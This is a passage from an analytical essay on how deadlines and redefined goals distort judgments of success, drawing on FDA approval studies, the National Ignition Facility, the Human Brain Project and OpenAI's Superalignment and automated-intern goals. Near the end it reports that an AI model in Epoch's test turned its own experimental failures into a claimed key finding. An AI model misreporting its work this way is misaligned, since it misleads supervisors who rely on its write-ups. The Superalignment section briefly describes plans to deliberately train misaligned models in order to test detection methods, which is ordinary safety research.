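The deadline also may not have caused the problems. Suppose easy drugs have a 5% risk and hard ones have a 15% risk, however long the FDA spends on them. If reviewers finish the easy ones early and are still working on the hard ones when the deadline arrives, the results will look just like Carpenter's even though hurrying did no harm.

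*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data from a longer period and again found that approvals bunched up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterward. The study also matched similar drugs to estimate a causal effect, although matching can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviews suffered most in their last stage, when officials settle the warnings on a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

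Carpenter and colleagues' explanation for why officials would hurry applies to other organizations too. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty may come quickly, whereas a bad decision can take years to come to light, if it ever does. But they also noted that deadlines could still be worthwhile overall if faster decisions did enough good.

Officials may hurry even when no rule gives them a date. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied informal deadlines such as the end of the year, using more than three decades of data from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved 18.6% of the drugs in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In the United States, the December share was 15.1%.

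Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before holidays. In the week before Thanksgiving, they rose only in the United States. Before Lunar New Year, they rose in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. Official targets cannot easily explain this pattern, because they set a number of days for each application and differ between countries. The FDA also reports its approvals by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an agency trying to improve its yearly total would hurry in September, not December. The economists think regulators want to finish pending work before a break.

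Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more reports of harm afterward, including hospitalizations and deaths. In the working-paper version, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) roughly estimated that hurried reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. This is not a net figure, because they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner.

They also tested several other explanations. The pattern remained when they accounted for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority status. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Applications did not surge in February, as they would have if companies had been timing them to get a hurried ten-month review ending in December. Regulators approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, and drugs from those Decembers had even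 more reports of harm.

This makes hurried judgment a more convincing explanation here than in the 2008 study, since a drug is unlikely to become more dangerous just because its review ends near a holiday. Some doubt remains because widely used drugs attract more reports of harm, and the economists could check this directly only in American data. They also didn't know when regulators rejected drugs, so they couldn't tell whether regulators become more lenient in December or just finish more decisions of every kind.

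### Teams that report on their own safety work

The word-puzzle experiment is the only one of these studies that tested cause and effect directly. It suggests that a team grading its own safety work should pay most attention to results close to the target. Suppose a laboratory has promised a method that finds 90% of the flaws planted in a model, and the team's first count is 89%. Someone outside the team should do the final count, using rules the team wrote before it saw any results (preregistration).

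Outside checks of the final score would not have helped at NASA or Livermore, where the trouble began with what people chose to report. These are case histories, so they can show how organizations lose warnings but not how often deadlines are to blame. A laboratory can still send written objections to everyone who receives the claim they dispute, and it can keep an unresolved safety problem on the agenda of every release decision, however managers classify it.

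The drug studies are observational, but they cover thousands of decisions, and the holiday pattern is hard to explain without some effect of hurry. They suggest that even an honest team should be wary of conclusions it reaches in the last days before a deadline. Cohen and colleagues proposed a "holding tank" in which regulators would review some drugs from busy periods again before final approval. A safety team could similarly announce a result on its due date as provisional and have people who did not work toward that date re-examine it a month later.

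## How success is redefined when the date arrives

A team can report every result accurately and still give people the wrong idea about whether it reached its goal, by changing the standard it judges the results against. Some leaders do this to hide a failure, but others have honest reasons, since research often shows that the original goal was a poor choice.

Redefinition of success takes at least five forms:

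- Demoting the goal. Leaders describe the promised result as one step toward a larger purpose, which the program is still serving.
- Changing the measure. They keep the name of the goal but calculate it differently.
- Counting subgoals. They report how many milestones the program completed, although the most important one is missing.
- Quoting an earlier, vaguer statement of the aim. Large programs usually describe their aims in several ways, and leaders can pick the version that fits the results.
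- Replacing the program. A new program with new dates takes over, as FreedomCAR did two years before the car partnership's production prototypes were due.

Two large programs, the National Ignition Facility and the Human Brain Project, provide examples of all five. The laser facility reached its goal ten years late, and the Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

### The National Ignition Campaign

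The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a $3.5 billion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its 192 beams enter a small cylinder called a hohlraum, which turns their light into X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a peppercorn-sized capsule, and the recoil compresses the hydrogen fuel inside. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse and release energy. Some of this energy comes out as fast helium nuclei, or alpha particles, which heat the fuel further and make more of it fuse. This alpha heating leads to ignition.

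Physicists usually describe the result by its gain:

gain = fusion energy released ÷ laser energy delivered to the target

At a gain of 1, the reaction releases as much energy as the laser delivered.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, pays for NIF. NIF's National Ignition Campaign ran from October 2010 to September 30, 2012, and its last milestone was a gain of 1. The team planned to begin its first complete ignition experiments by September 2011, which left about a year to reach ignition.

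The planners were so confident because computer simulations had predicted which laser pulses and capsules should work. Christopher Deeney, an NNSA official, said afterward that they had based the schedule on these codes "being a good guide" to ignition, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012). The planners had in effect scheduled a discovery goal as if it were a delivery goal. About 80% of NIF's time over the two years went to ignition experiments.

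Outside experts reviewed the campaign regularly. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarizes the sixth review, for which ten experts met on May 31, 2012. The NNSA asked each of them to estimate the chance of ignition by the end of December, three months after the official deadline. None thought it likely, and Crandall summed up their view as "highly unlikely."

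The reviewers highly praised the laser, the capsules and the measuring instruments, but the fuel was not behaving as the codes had predicted. The designers wanted it to implode at 370 kilometers a second, but above about 300, material from the capsule mixed into the fuel and reduced the yield. The pressure at the center was only a third to a half of what ignition required. According to the codes, these capsules should have ignited or at least shown substantial alpha heating, so the codes were of limited use for deciding what to try next.

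The campaign also had a progress score that combined the energy yield with the density of the compressed fuel. A shot that released 1 megajoule would score 1.0. The team had reached 0.1. Even a score of 1.0 would have fallen short of the final milestone, because 1 megajoule is little more than half the energy the laser delivered.

The reviewers supported the experiments planned for the rest of the year. If those experiments did not produce alpha heating and substantial further progress, the reviewers wanted the NNSA to switch to a broader program that would study the physics and improve the models. Crandall sent this advice to the NNSA in July, more than two months before the deadline.

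### How officials described the miss

The campaign ended without ignition or significant alpha heating. Donald Cook, the NNSA's deputy administrator for defense programs, acknowledged both failures but said, "Ignition was never the endgame." For him, the endgame was stockpile stewardship, the effort to keep nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions.

Cook was returning to a broader aim that did come first. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) recounts how Victor Reis, who helped create the stewardship program, recalled that NIF began as a lifeline for Livermore after the Cold War, when some people thought the country no longer needed the laboratory. But the NNSA had also set a date for ignition and devoted most of the laser's time to it. NIF could be useful to the weapons program and still have missed its most important milestone.

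The NNSA was inconsistent about demoting ignition. In December 2012, Jeff Quintenz, who ran its fusion office, told a fusion conference that ignition was still the office's principal goal. His slides, *Inertial Fusion in NNSA* (Quintenz, 2012), also reported that the campaign had completed "5 of 7" key milestones.

| Milestone | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the facility for ignition shots | March 2011 | Completed |
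| Get the first ignition diagnostics working | March 2011 | Completed |
| Begin complete ignition experiments | September 2011 | Completed |
| Run the first experiments to tune the fuel | September 2011 | Completed |
| Operate the laser at 1.8 megajoules | March 2012 | Completed |
| Demonstrate limited alpha heating | June 2012 | Missed |
| Reach a gain of 1 | September 2012 | Missed |

The team completed five of its seven milestones, but that 71% overstates how close it came to ignition. Those five required only working equipment and experiments, so the team could have completed them even if ignition were physically impossible. The two it missed were the only ones that required the fuel to heat itself. The progress score of 0.1 gives a better idea of how far the team still had to go.

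Quintenz named the missing milestones on the same slide, so his audience had the information it needed. A count like this does more harm when others repeat it without the list.

### The arithmetic of gain

In the fall of 2013, NIF set a new record for fusion energy. Statements about the shot announced that it had reached "scientific break-even," because the fusion reaction had released more energy than the imploding fuel had received. Physicists call this ratio the fuel gain:

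fuel gain = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the fuel

*Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a short critique of these statements, put NIF's best gain on laser energy at 0.0078. That is compatible with a fuel gain above 1. If the laser delivered about 1.8 megajoules, fusion released about 14 kilojoules (0.0078 × 1,800 kilojoules). The fuel gain could be above 1 only if the fuel received less than 14 kilojoules, or under 1% of the laser's energy. The hohlraum and the rest of the capsule absorbed nearly all of the remaining energy.

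Fuel gain is useful to researchers because it shows how well the fuel performs, separately from how much energy is lost on the way to it. The problem was the name, because laser-fusion researchers had used "scientific break-even" for about forty years to mean a gain of 1 on laser energy, and Livermore itself had published that definition. In 2007 Edward Moses, who headed the NIF project, described its goal as producing more energy than there was in the laser pulse. To meet that standard, the 2013 shot would have needed to release about 128 times as much energy as it did.

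A year after the 2012 deadline, NIF's fuel passed a different threshold from the one the campaign had promised. Someone who knew the old definition could easily have concluded that NIF had met its original goal late.

### The slower program and ignition

After the deadline, the NNSA planned to use more than half of NIF's experiments for purposes other than ignition. A second review panel, chaired by the former laboratory director Alvin Trivelpiece, had urged the agency not to cut the program for missing its date. According to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012), the panel wrote that deadlines for this kind of discovery science were "often unrealistic!" Moses agreed that science does not normally produce results on a schedule.

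The argument is sound, but it would have been more useful at the start. According to AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016), NIF's supporters gave virtual assurances of ignition in 2009.

By 2016 the NNSA was no longer sure that NIF could achieve ignition. It set a new goal of determining by 2020 whether the machine could do so. Stephen Dean, who led a nonprofit that promotes fusion power, thought officials were protecting themselves and said, "They don't want to be held to ignition." The new goal was easier because the NNSA could meet it even by showing that NIF couldn't achieve ignition.

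Investigating why the fuel had not ignited was also a sensible research goal, because a team could promise to do that but could not promise ignition. In its review, the NNSA blamed the earlier failure on codes that left out necessary physics and on "a failed approach to scientific program management," and acknowledged that no known design would guarantee ignition.

On December 5, 2022, NIF released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This met a 2007 National Research Council standard for ignition, ten years and two months after the campaign's deadline. The gain still depended on what people counted as the input.

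| Energy counted as input | Amount (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray energy that reached the capsule | About 0.25 | About 13 |
| Laser light | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Electricity from the grid | About 300 | About 0.01 |

The middle row is the right one for judging the 2012 promise, because the campaign had defined its goal in terms of laser light. Someone planning a power plant would care most about the last row.

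Several improvements led to the successful shot. Researchers had learned which capsule defects mattered and had tested different capsule and hohlraum designs. They used a diamond shell about 10% thicker than earlier ones, and engineers had toughened the laser's optics so it could deliver more energy without damage. In 2024 the team raised the yield to 5.2 megajoules, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). The team is now preparing to upgrade the laser from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules and hopes for yields above 30 megajoules.

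The May 2012 reviewers were right to doubt that ignition would come that year. Several thought it might take only a few more years, so even skeptical experts who knew the data well underestimated the delay. But if Congress had treated the missed deadline as proof that the idea did not work, it would have closed a program that later succeeded.

### The Human Brain Project's many goals

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a ten-year European program that started in October 2013. Its founder was Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Its leaders had described its goal in several ways before it began, though many people remember the goal as simulating a human brain on a supercomputer.

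In an October 2010 proposal, the Human Brain Project said its main goal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain." The project also proposed what it called a litmus test, in which scientists would compare the behavior of simulated neurons, circuits and brains with data from real ones.

Markram was bolder in public. In June 2012, while the HBP was competing for up to €1 billion of European money, he wrote in *Scientific American* that the goal was a "complete simulation of the human brain" (Markram, 2012). A chart with the article showed a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain in 2023. He did mention some limits, including that even the next generation of supercomputers could not simulate a human brain in molecular detail.

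The proposal the project submitted that October was more cautious. According to a summary by the Human Brain Project (2013), the first goal was to build six computing platforms for brain researchers, covering areas such as simulation, medical data and robotics. These would support a worldwide effort to understand the brain and "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities." The official description in CORDIS, the European Union's project database, used the same phrase. "Ultimately" sets no date, so the leaders could correctly say they had not formally promised a simulated brain by 2023.

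But Markram's dated version got the public's attention. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (Scientific American, first published in *Nature* in August 2023) reports his claim that the HBP could simulate the brain at the level of cells within a decade. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal." If he is right, the project had the ambitious version to help it win funding and was protected by the cautious version when it was judged.

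### The protest and the turn to infrastructure

The HBP got into trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition from the core program, and a network of 18 laboratories left. On July 7, neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Portugal, described the HBP as a narrow computing effort that, "contrary to how it was sold," had no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works.

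Two reviews in March 2015 largely supported the critics. The European Commission's reviewers told the project to state its goals clearly and "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations," according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. All but two members of a 27-scientist mediation committee agreed with the critics on almost every point, Scientific American later reported. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the committee wanted the project's leaders to break the proposed simulation into smaller, better-defined pieces, set concrete objectives they could achieve in the time available, and bring research on cognition back into the program.

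The HBP's board had already voted in February to disband the executive committee. The new leaders brought back research on cognition and gave more weight to building tools for other scientists. Their 2016 paper, *The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues), says the objectives "were adjusted" after the first outside review to emphasize infrastructure, which it calls the project's primary objective.

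The simulation gradually became one item among many rather than being dropped outright. In September 2015, six months after the mediators reported, a presentation by the Human Brain Project (2015) to its funders still listed a "Working simulation of the brain" among the things it would develop. This demotion, unlike Cook's, came eight years before the program ended, on the advice of outsiders who had explained their reasons.

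### How people judged the finished project

The Human Brain Project (HBP) stopped funding research in September 2023. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union. In a closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's leaders quoted a 2012 statement of its goal and wrote that "the HBP has delivered."

The quotation comes from the abstract of the Human Brain Project's *The HBP Report*, in which the project's founders set out their plans for the European Commission. In this version, the project should lay the technical foundations for a new kind of brain research and stimulate a community effort toward new knowledge, treatments and computers. This version does not mention emulating the brain's capabilities, which both the 2012 proposal and the official project description had included.

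| Version of the goal | Key words | Date for a simulated human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project, October 2010 | "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain" | None |
| Markram, June 2012 | "complete simulation of the human brain" | 2023, in a chart |
| *The HBP Report*, 2012, quoted in the 2023 brochure | "lay the technical foundations" | Simulation not part of the stated goal |
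| Human Brain Project, on its October 2012 proposal | "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities" | None |

A large, competent program could hardly fail to meet the goal as the brochure states it. Hundreds of researchers spent ten years building software and sharing data, and that work was almost certain to lay some foundations. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a 2024 paper on the future of the field, describes the aim even more loosely, as a deeper understanding of the brain.

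In the brochure's section on supercomputers, the leaders called wider access to computing an important step toward "the original aim of large-scale, detailed brain simulations." Markram's chart had dated those simulations to 2023, but the leaders were treating them as future work.

The following year, a panel of five independent scientists published an assessment for the European Commission, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). In their executive summary, they gave the HBP's specific objective as an infrastructure for collecting, sharing and modeling data about the brain. They judged the project a success by that standard because it had built EBRAINS, an online platform with data, models and tools, which had 8,475 returning users by the project's end. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* welcomed their "strongly positive conclusion."

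The panel reported that the HBP had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance indicators, especially those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Its summary gives no results for the other six. Counts like these are a reasonable way to judge a platform, but they don't measure whether anyone has built a model that behaves like a brain, which was the litmus test in 2010.

Pipa and colleagues quoted the original grant proposal, including its hope of emulating the brain's computational capabilities, but did not say in their summary whether the project had achieved this. Elsewhere they wrote that linking the smallest parts of the brain to behavior was still at an early stage, and that simulating large models cell by cell was too expensive for most researchers.

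Critics judged the HBP by its larger ambitions. *Nature*'s reporter concluded that it had not simulated the whole human brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project. Fred Wolf, who left it after signing the protest letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and did not see one. *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) notes that critics' questions about large projects tend to go unanswered even when they are apt.

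These judgments can all be correct, because people were judging the project against different goals. The HBP produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, and its researchers started a trial of personalized brain models for epilepsy surgery that recruited 356 patients. Measured against the 2012 proposal, the project built the infrastructure but did not emulate the brain, and the brochure mentioned only the part that went well.

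### Separating learning from redefinition

If people could never change a goal, they would have to keep working toward targets they knew were wrong. To tell legitimate learning from redefinition, it helps to ask whether the leaders announced the change before they knew the result, whether they gave a reason, and whether someone still graded the old goal.

Leaders who choose a measure of success after seeing the results can easily pick a flattering one. Suppose a program has failed at its real aim, but its leaders could report any of six measures, each with a 20% chance of looking like success by luck. If they have to choose one in advance, the chance of a false success is 20%. If they can look at all six first, it rises to 74% (1 − 0.8⁶), provided the measures are independent. Medical researchers call this problem outcome switching when it occurs in clinical trials.

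The table applies the three questions to the main changes at NIF and the HBP.

| Change | Announced before the result? | Reason given? | Old goal still graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF reviewers propose a broader program, July 2012 | Yes, but failure already looked likely | Yes | Yes |
| Statements call fuel gain "scientific break-even," 2013 | No | Unclear | By critics |
| NNSA asks whether NIF can ignite at all, 2016 | No, the original date had passed | Yes | Yes |
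| HBP turns toward infrastructure, 2015–16 | Yes | Yes | By critics |
| HBP brochure quotes the vaguer goal, 2023 | No | No | By critics |

The first question is the easiest to get around, because people inside a program usually know it is failing long before the public does. They can change the goal early and appear to have planned ahead. NIF's reviewers had two years of disappointing data when they suggested a broader program. Their advice was still legitimate, because they explained the problem and left the September deadline in place.

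A change made after the result can also be honest. The NNSA had to decide what to do with a working laser after 2012 and could hardly have set its next goal before it knew how the campaign had ended. The 2016 goal was for future work and did not turn the earlier failure into a success. The 2013 statements went further by applying the old goal's name to a new result.

A program's reasons for changing its goal help outsiders judge whether the change makes sense, but almost any program can find a plausible reason. The Human Brain Project's leaders had excellent reasons to concentrate on infrastructure, which explain why they stopped pursuing a complete simulation. The brochure could have given those reasons and also stated plainly that the project had not produced the simulation.

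Grading the old goal is the most important of the three because it lets readers reach their own verdict even if the change came late or the reason was weak. Leaders only have to print the original wording next to the new one and report a result for each, but they may resist if they expect their funders to punish any miss. NIF's history suggests that funders should be more patient with discovery goals. It also shows the benefit of keeping the old standard. Physicists went on measuring gain against laser energy, so everyone could recognize the 2022 shot as the result that the campaign had promised for 2012.

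## OpenAI's dated goals: Superalignment and the automated researcher

The fusion team at NIF missed its deadline, but ten years later physicists could still compare a new result with the original goal. That would be much harder with OpenAI's Superalignment program. OpenAI shut it down in May 2024, ten months into a four-year term, and seems never to have evaluated it. OpenAI declared success on its next dated goal, the automated research intern, in the month it was due. Outsiders have trouble checking that claim too, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a test for it in advance.

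### A plan to automate alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI explained that it planned to build an automated alignment researcher and scale up its work with vast amounts of compute, rather than have its own staff solve superintelligence alignment by hand. The supply of good researchers would then limit the work less, because a laboratory can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

This helps only if people can trust what the automated researcher produces, so OpenAI planned three lines of work. First, during training, other AI systems would help people judge answers too difficult for them to judge alone, and the team would study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks nobody can supervise. Second, the team would validate the trained model by automating the search for harmful behavior and for problems inside the model. Third, it would deliberately train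 some misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst cases.

The team could have based good milestones on the deliberately misaligned models, since it would have known in advance what there was to find. But OpenAI said it would share more of its roadmap later and attached no dates or pass marks to any of this work. This spared the team the constant preparation for demonstrations that had taken over Martin Marietta's schedule, but in the spring of 2024 nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the program was on track.

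OpenAI said it was "not guaranteed to succeed." If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, OpenAI hoped the findings would at least help the research community plan. That is a sensible fallback for a discovery goal, but it depends on someone recording how far the work got.

### What 20% of the compute could mean

Like The Decoder, other publications simplified OpenAI's pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date." The South China Morning Post presented it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and a Center for AI Safety newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute." Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

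People close to the team were also unsure what the 20% figure meant. A source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said nobody had set clear metrics for calculating it. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 can do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute doubles annually, giving it 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the four years. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the readings differ.

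| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 14% | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The words "to date" rule out the most generous reading, although many readers in 2023 came away with something close to it. The other three readings are all defensible. The team needed to know which one applied, because a researcher planning an experiment for the first winter would have had ten times as much compute under one reading as under another.

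### Ten months of work

In December 2023 the team published a paper on whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, a much older system that made many mistakes. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, though not as well as it could have with correct answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how laboratories align their models.

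Kahn reported that a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between allocations. His sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though the team's total compute never came near the promised amount. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

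The sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or equity. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until "we finally reached a breaking point."

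None of this proves that OpenAI broke its pledge, since the wording allowed it to wait until the fourth year to provide most of the compute. But anyone who defends the company this way would have to explain why it never told the team about such a plan.

Office politics seems a likelier cause of the program's end than the deadline, which was still more than three years away and probably had little to do with it. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after that, though another said the team had been short from the start.

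Congress followed Apollo's deadline with a budget that NASA could spend on the Moon. Superalignment had a public deadline and a public compute pledge, but the executives who made those commitments still decided each quarter how much compute the team would get. Such commitments put little pressure on executives who can ignore them without explaining why.

OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by thanking him and calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop." Kahn took this as a shift toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on making much more powerful ones safe. In the passages Kahn quotes, Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to the four-year goal.

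OpenAI's original announcement was still online in September 2026, with no note that the program had ended. The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish an account of which core challenges its researchers did and didn't solve and how much compute they used.

### What OpenAI meant by an intern

In October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki set the next dated goals and defined them by job title. Altman expected an intern-level assistant first, then "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and called these goals the "core thrust of our research program," according to Engadget. The Information reported that Pachocki also used a research intern as the yardstick.

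A job title gives a rough idea of what to expect, but it is a poor test. Some research interns spend the summer cleaning data, while others write a paper that changes their field. Interns also improve over the summer and can often tell when an assignment makes no sense. It was not clear which of these abilities the AI needed.

In March 2026, about six months before the deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) gave a more specific description of an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle tasks that take a person a few days. On September 6, OpenAI used the same task length in its own definition but specified "well-defined research tasks under human direction."

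OpenAI therefore did not invent the task length after seeing its final results, which counts in its favor. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" do describe an easier goal than "autonomous," although an intern who gets an assignment and then works alone arguably meets both descriptions. It's hard to call this a redefinition of success, because the October 2025 wording was so loose that almost any result would have met it.

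In its September report, OpenAI linked to the original announcement but cited no test that it had published beforehand. Its definition also uses the word "can" without giving a success rate, so a system that finishes one three-day task in ten would meet it, as would one that finishes nine in ten. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded it.

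### The evidence in OpenAI's September report

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, the figure that attracted the most attention. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

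OpenAI's figure measures how long its agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bug and gives up still adds one agent-workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately described it as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

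OpenAI also reported that researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The agents may have helped, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a great deal over that period, which would allow more experiments even without agents. More experiments also don't necessarily mean more progress, because if people still have to decide which results matter, the extra results may just wait for review.

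Success rates are the closest measure of what the word "intern" implies. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, and the definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days.

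A count of interventions doesn't distinguish trivial ones, such as approving a purchase of computing time, from those that save the whole task. Human interns ask questions too, so a fair comparison would require data on how often interns at OpenAI get stuck on the same assignments.

The rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 67%, but the real rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Research tasks with no clear outcome are probably the ones that require the most judgment, so this omission matters more for a researcher than for, say, a website tester.

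In November OpenAI published a follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents succeeded without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models and serve them to users. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development," according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

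These are fast gains, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing numbers that critics could use against it. By the same numbers, a month after the deadline its agents, working alone, failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person half a day to a full day.

### How the models did on outside tests

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

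In October the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have gotten credit for the easier items on each list. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

One of the mistakes is especially relevant to automated research. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could generate, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

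Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

This does not refute OpenAI's claim. Epoch held the models to the standard of an employee, which plenty of human interns would also fail. The test had only 11 tasks, and they included graphic design, which has little to do with training AI models. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

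Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, favor OpenAI more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can finish. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These tasks fit OpenAI's "few days" well, and because their answers could be checked, they also fit "well-defined."

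But the models did worse on the open-ended work in METR's tests. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers to use, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar," whereas a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar." METR had only a few tasks of this kind, and most of its human completion times were estimates, as Faisal noted.

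The models also seem to do much better on METR's checkable tasks than on everyday work at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) compared the two at a success rate of 80%, which is stricter than the 50% METR usually reports. He calculated that the task length estimated from METR's chart was 33 times the length OpenAI's agents could handle in practice. Faisal puts the practical figure at an adjusted 16 minutes, which would make the chart-based estimate about nine hours.

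OpenAI itself reported a gap of this kind, but people disagree about what it means. Work inside a company is often messy, and an agent may not know why a colleague wrote code a certain way. Researchers may also give agents a different mix of tasks from the one METR chose, perhaps including long shots they would never have tried themselves. In that case, a low success rate could understate what the agents can do.

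The answer to whether OpenAI met its goal therefore depends on which test one applies.

| Possible test for a research intern | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can complete some well-defined tasks of a few days, with human help | OpenAI's September report | Met, by OpenAI's account |
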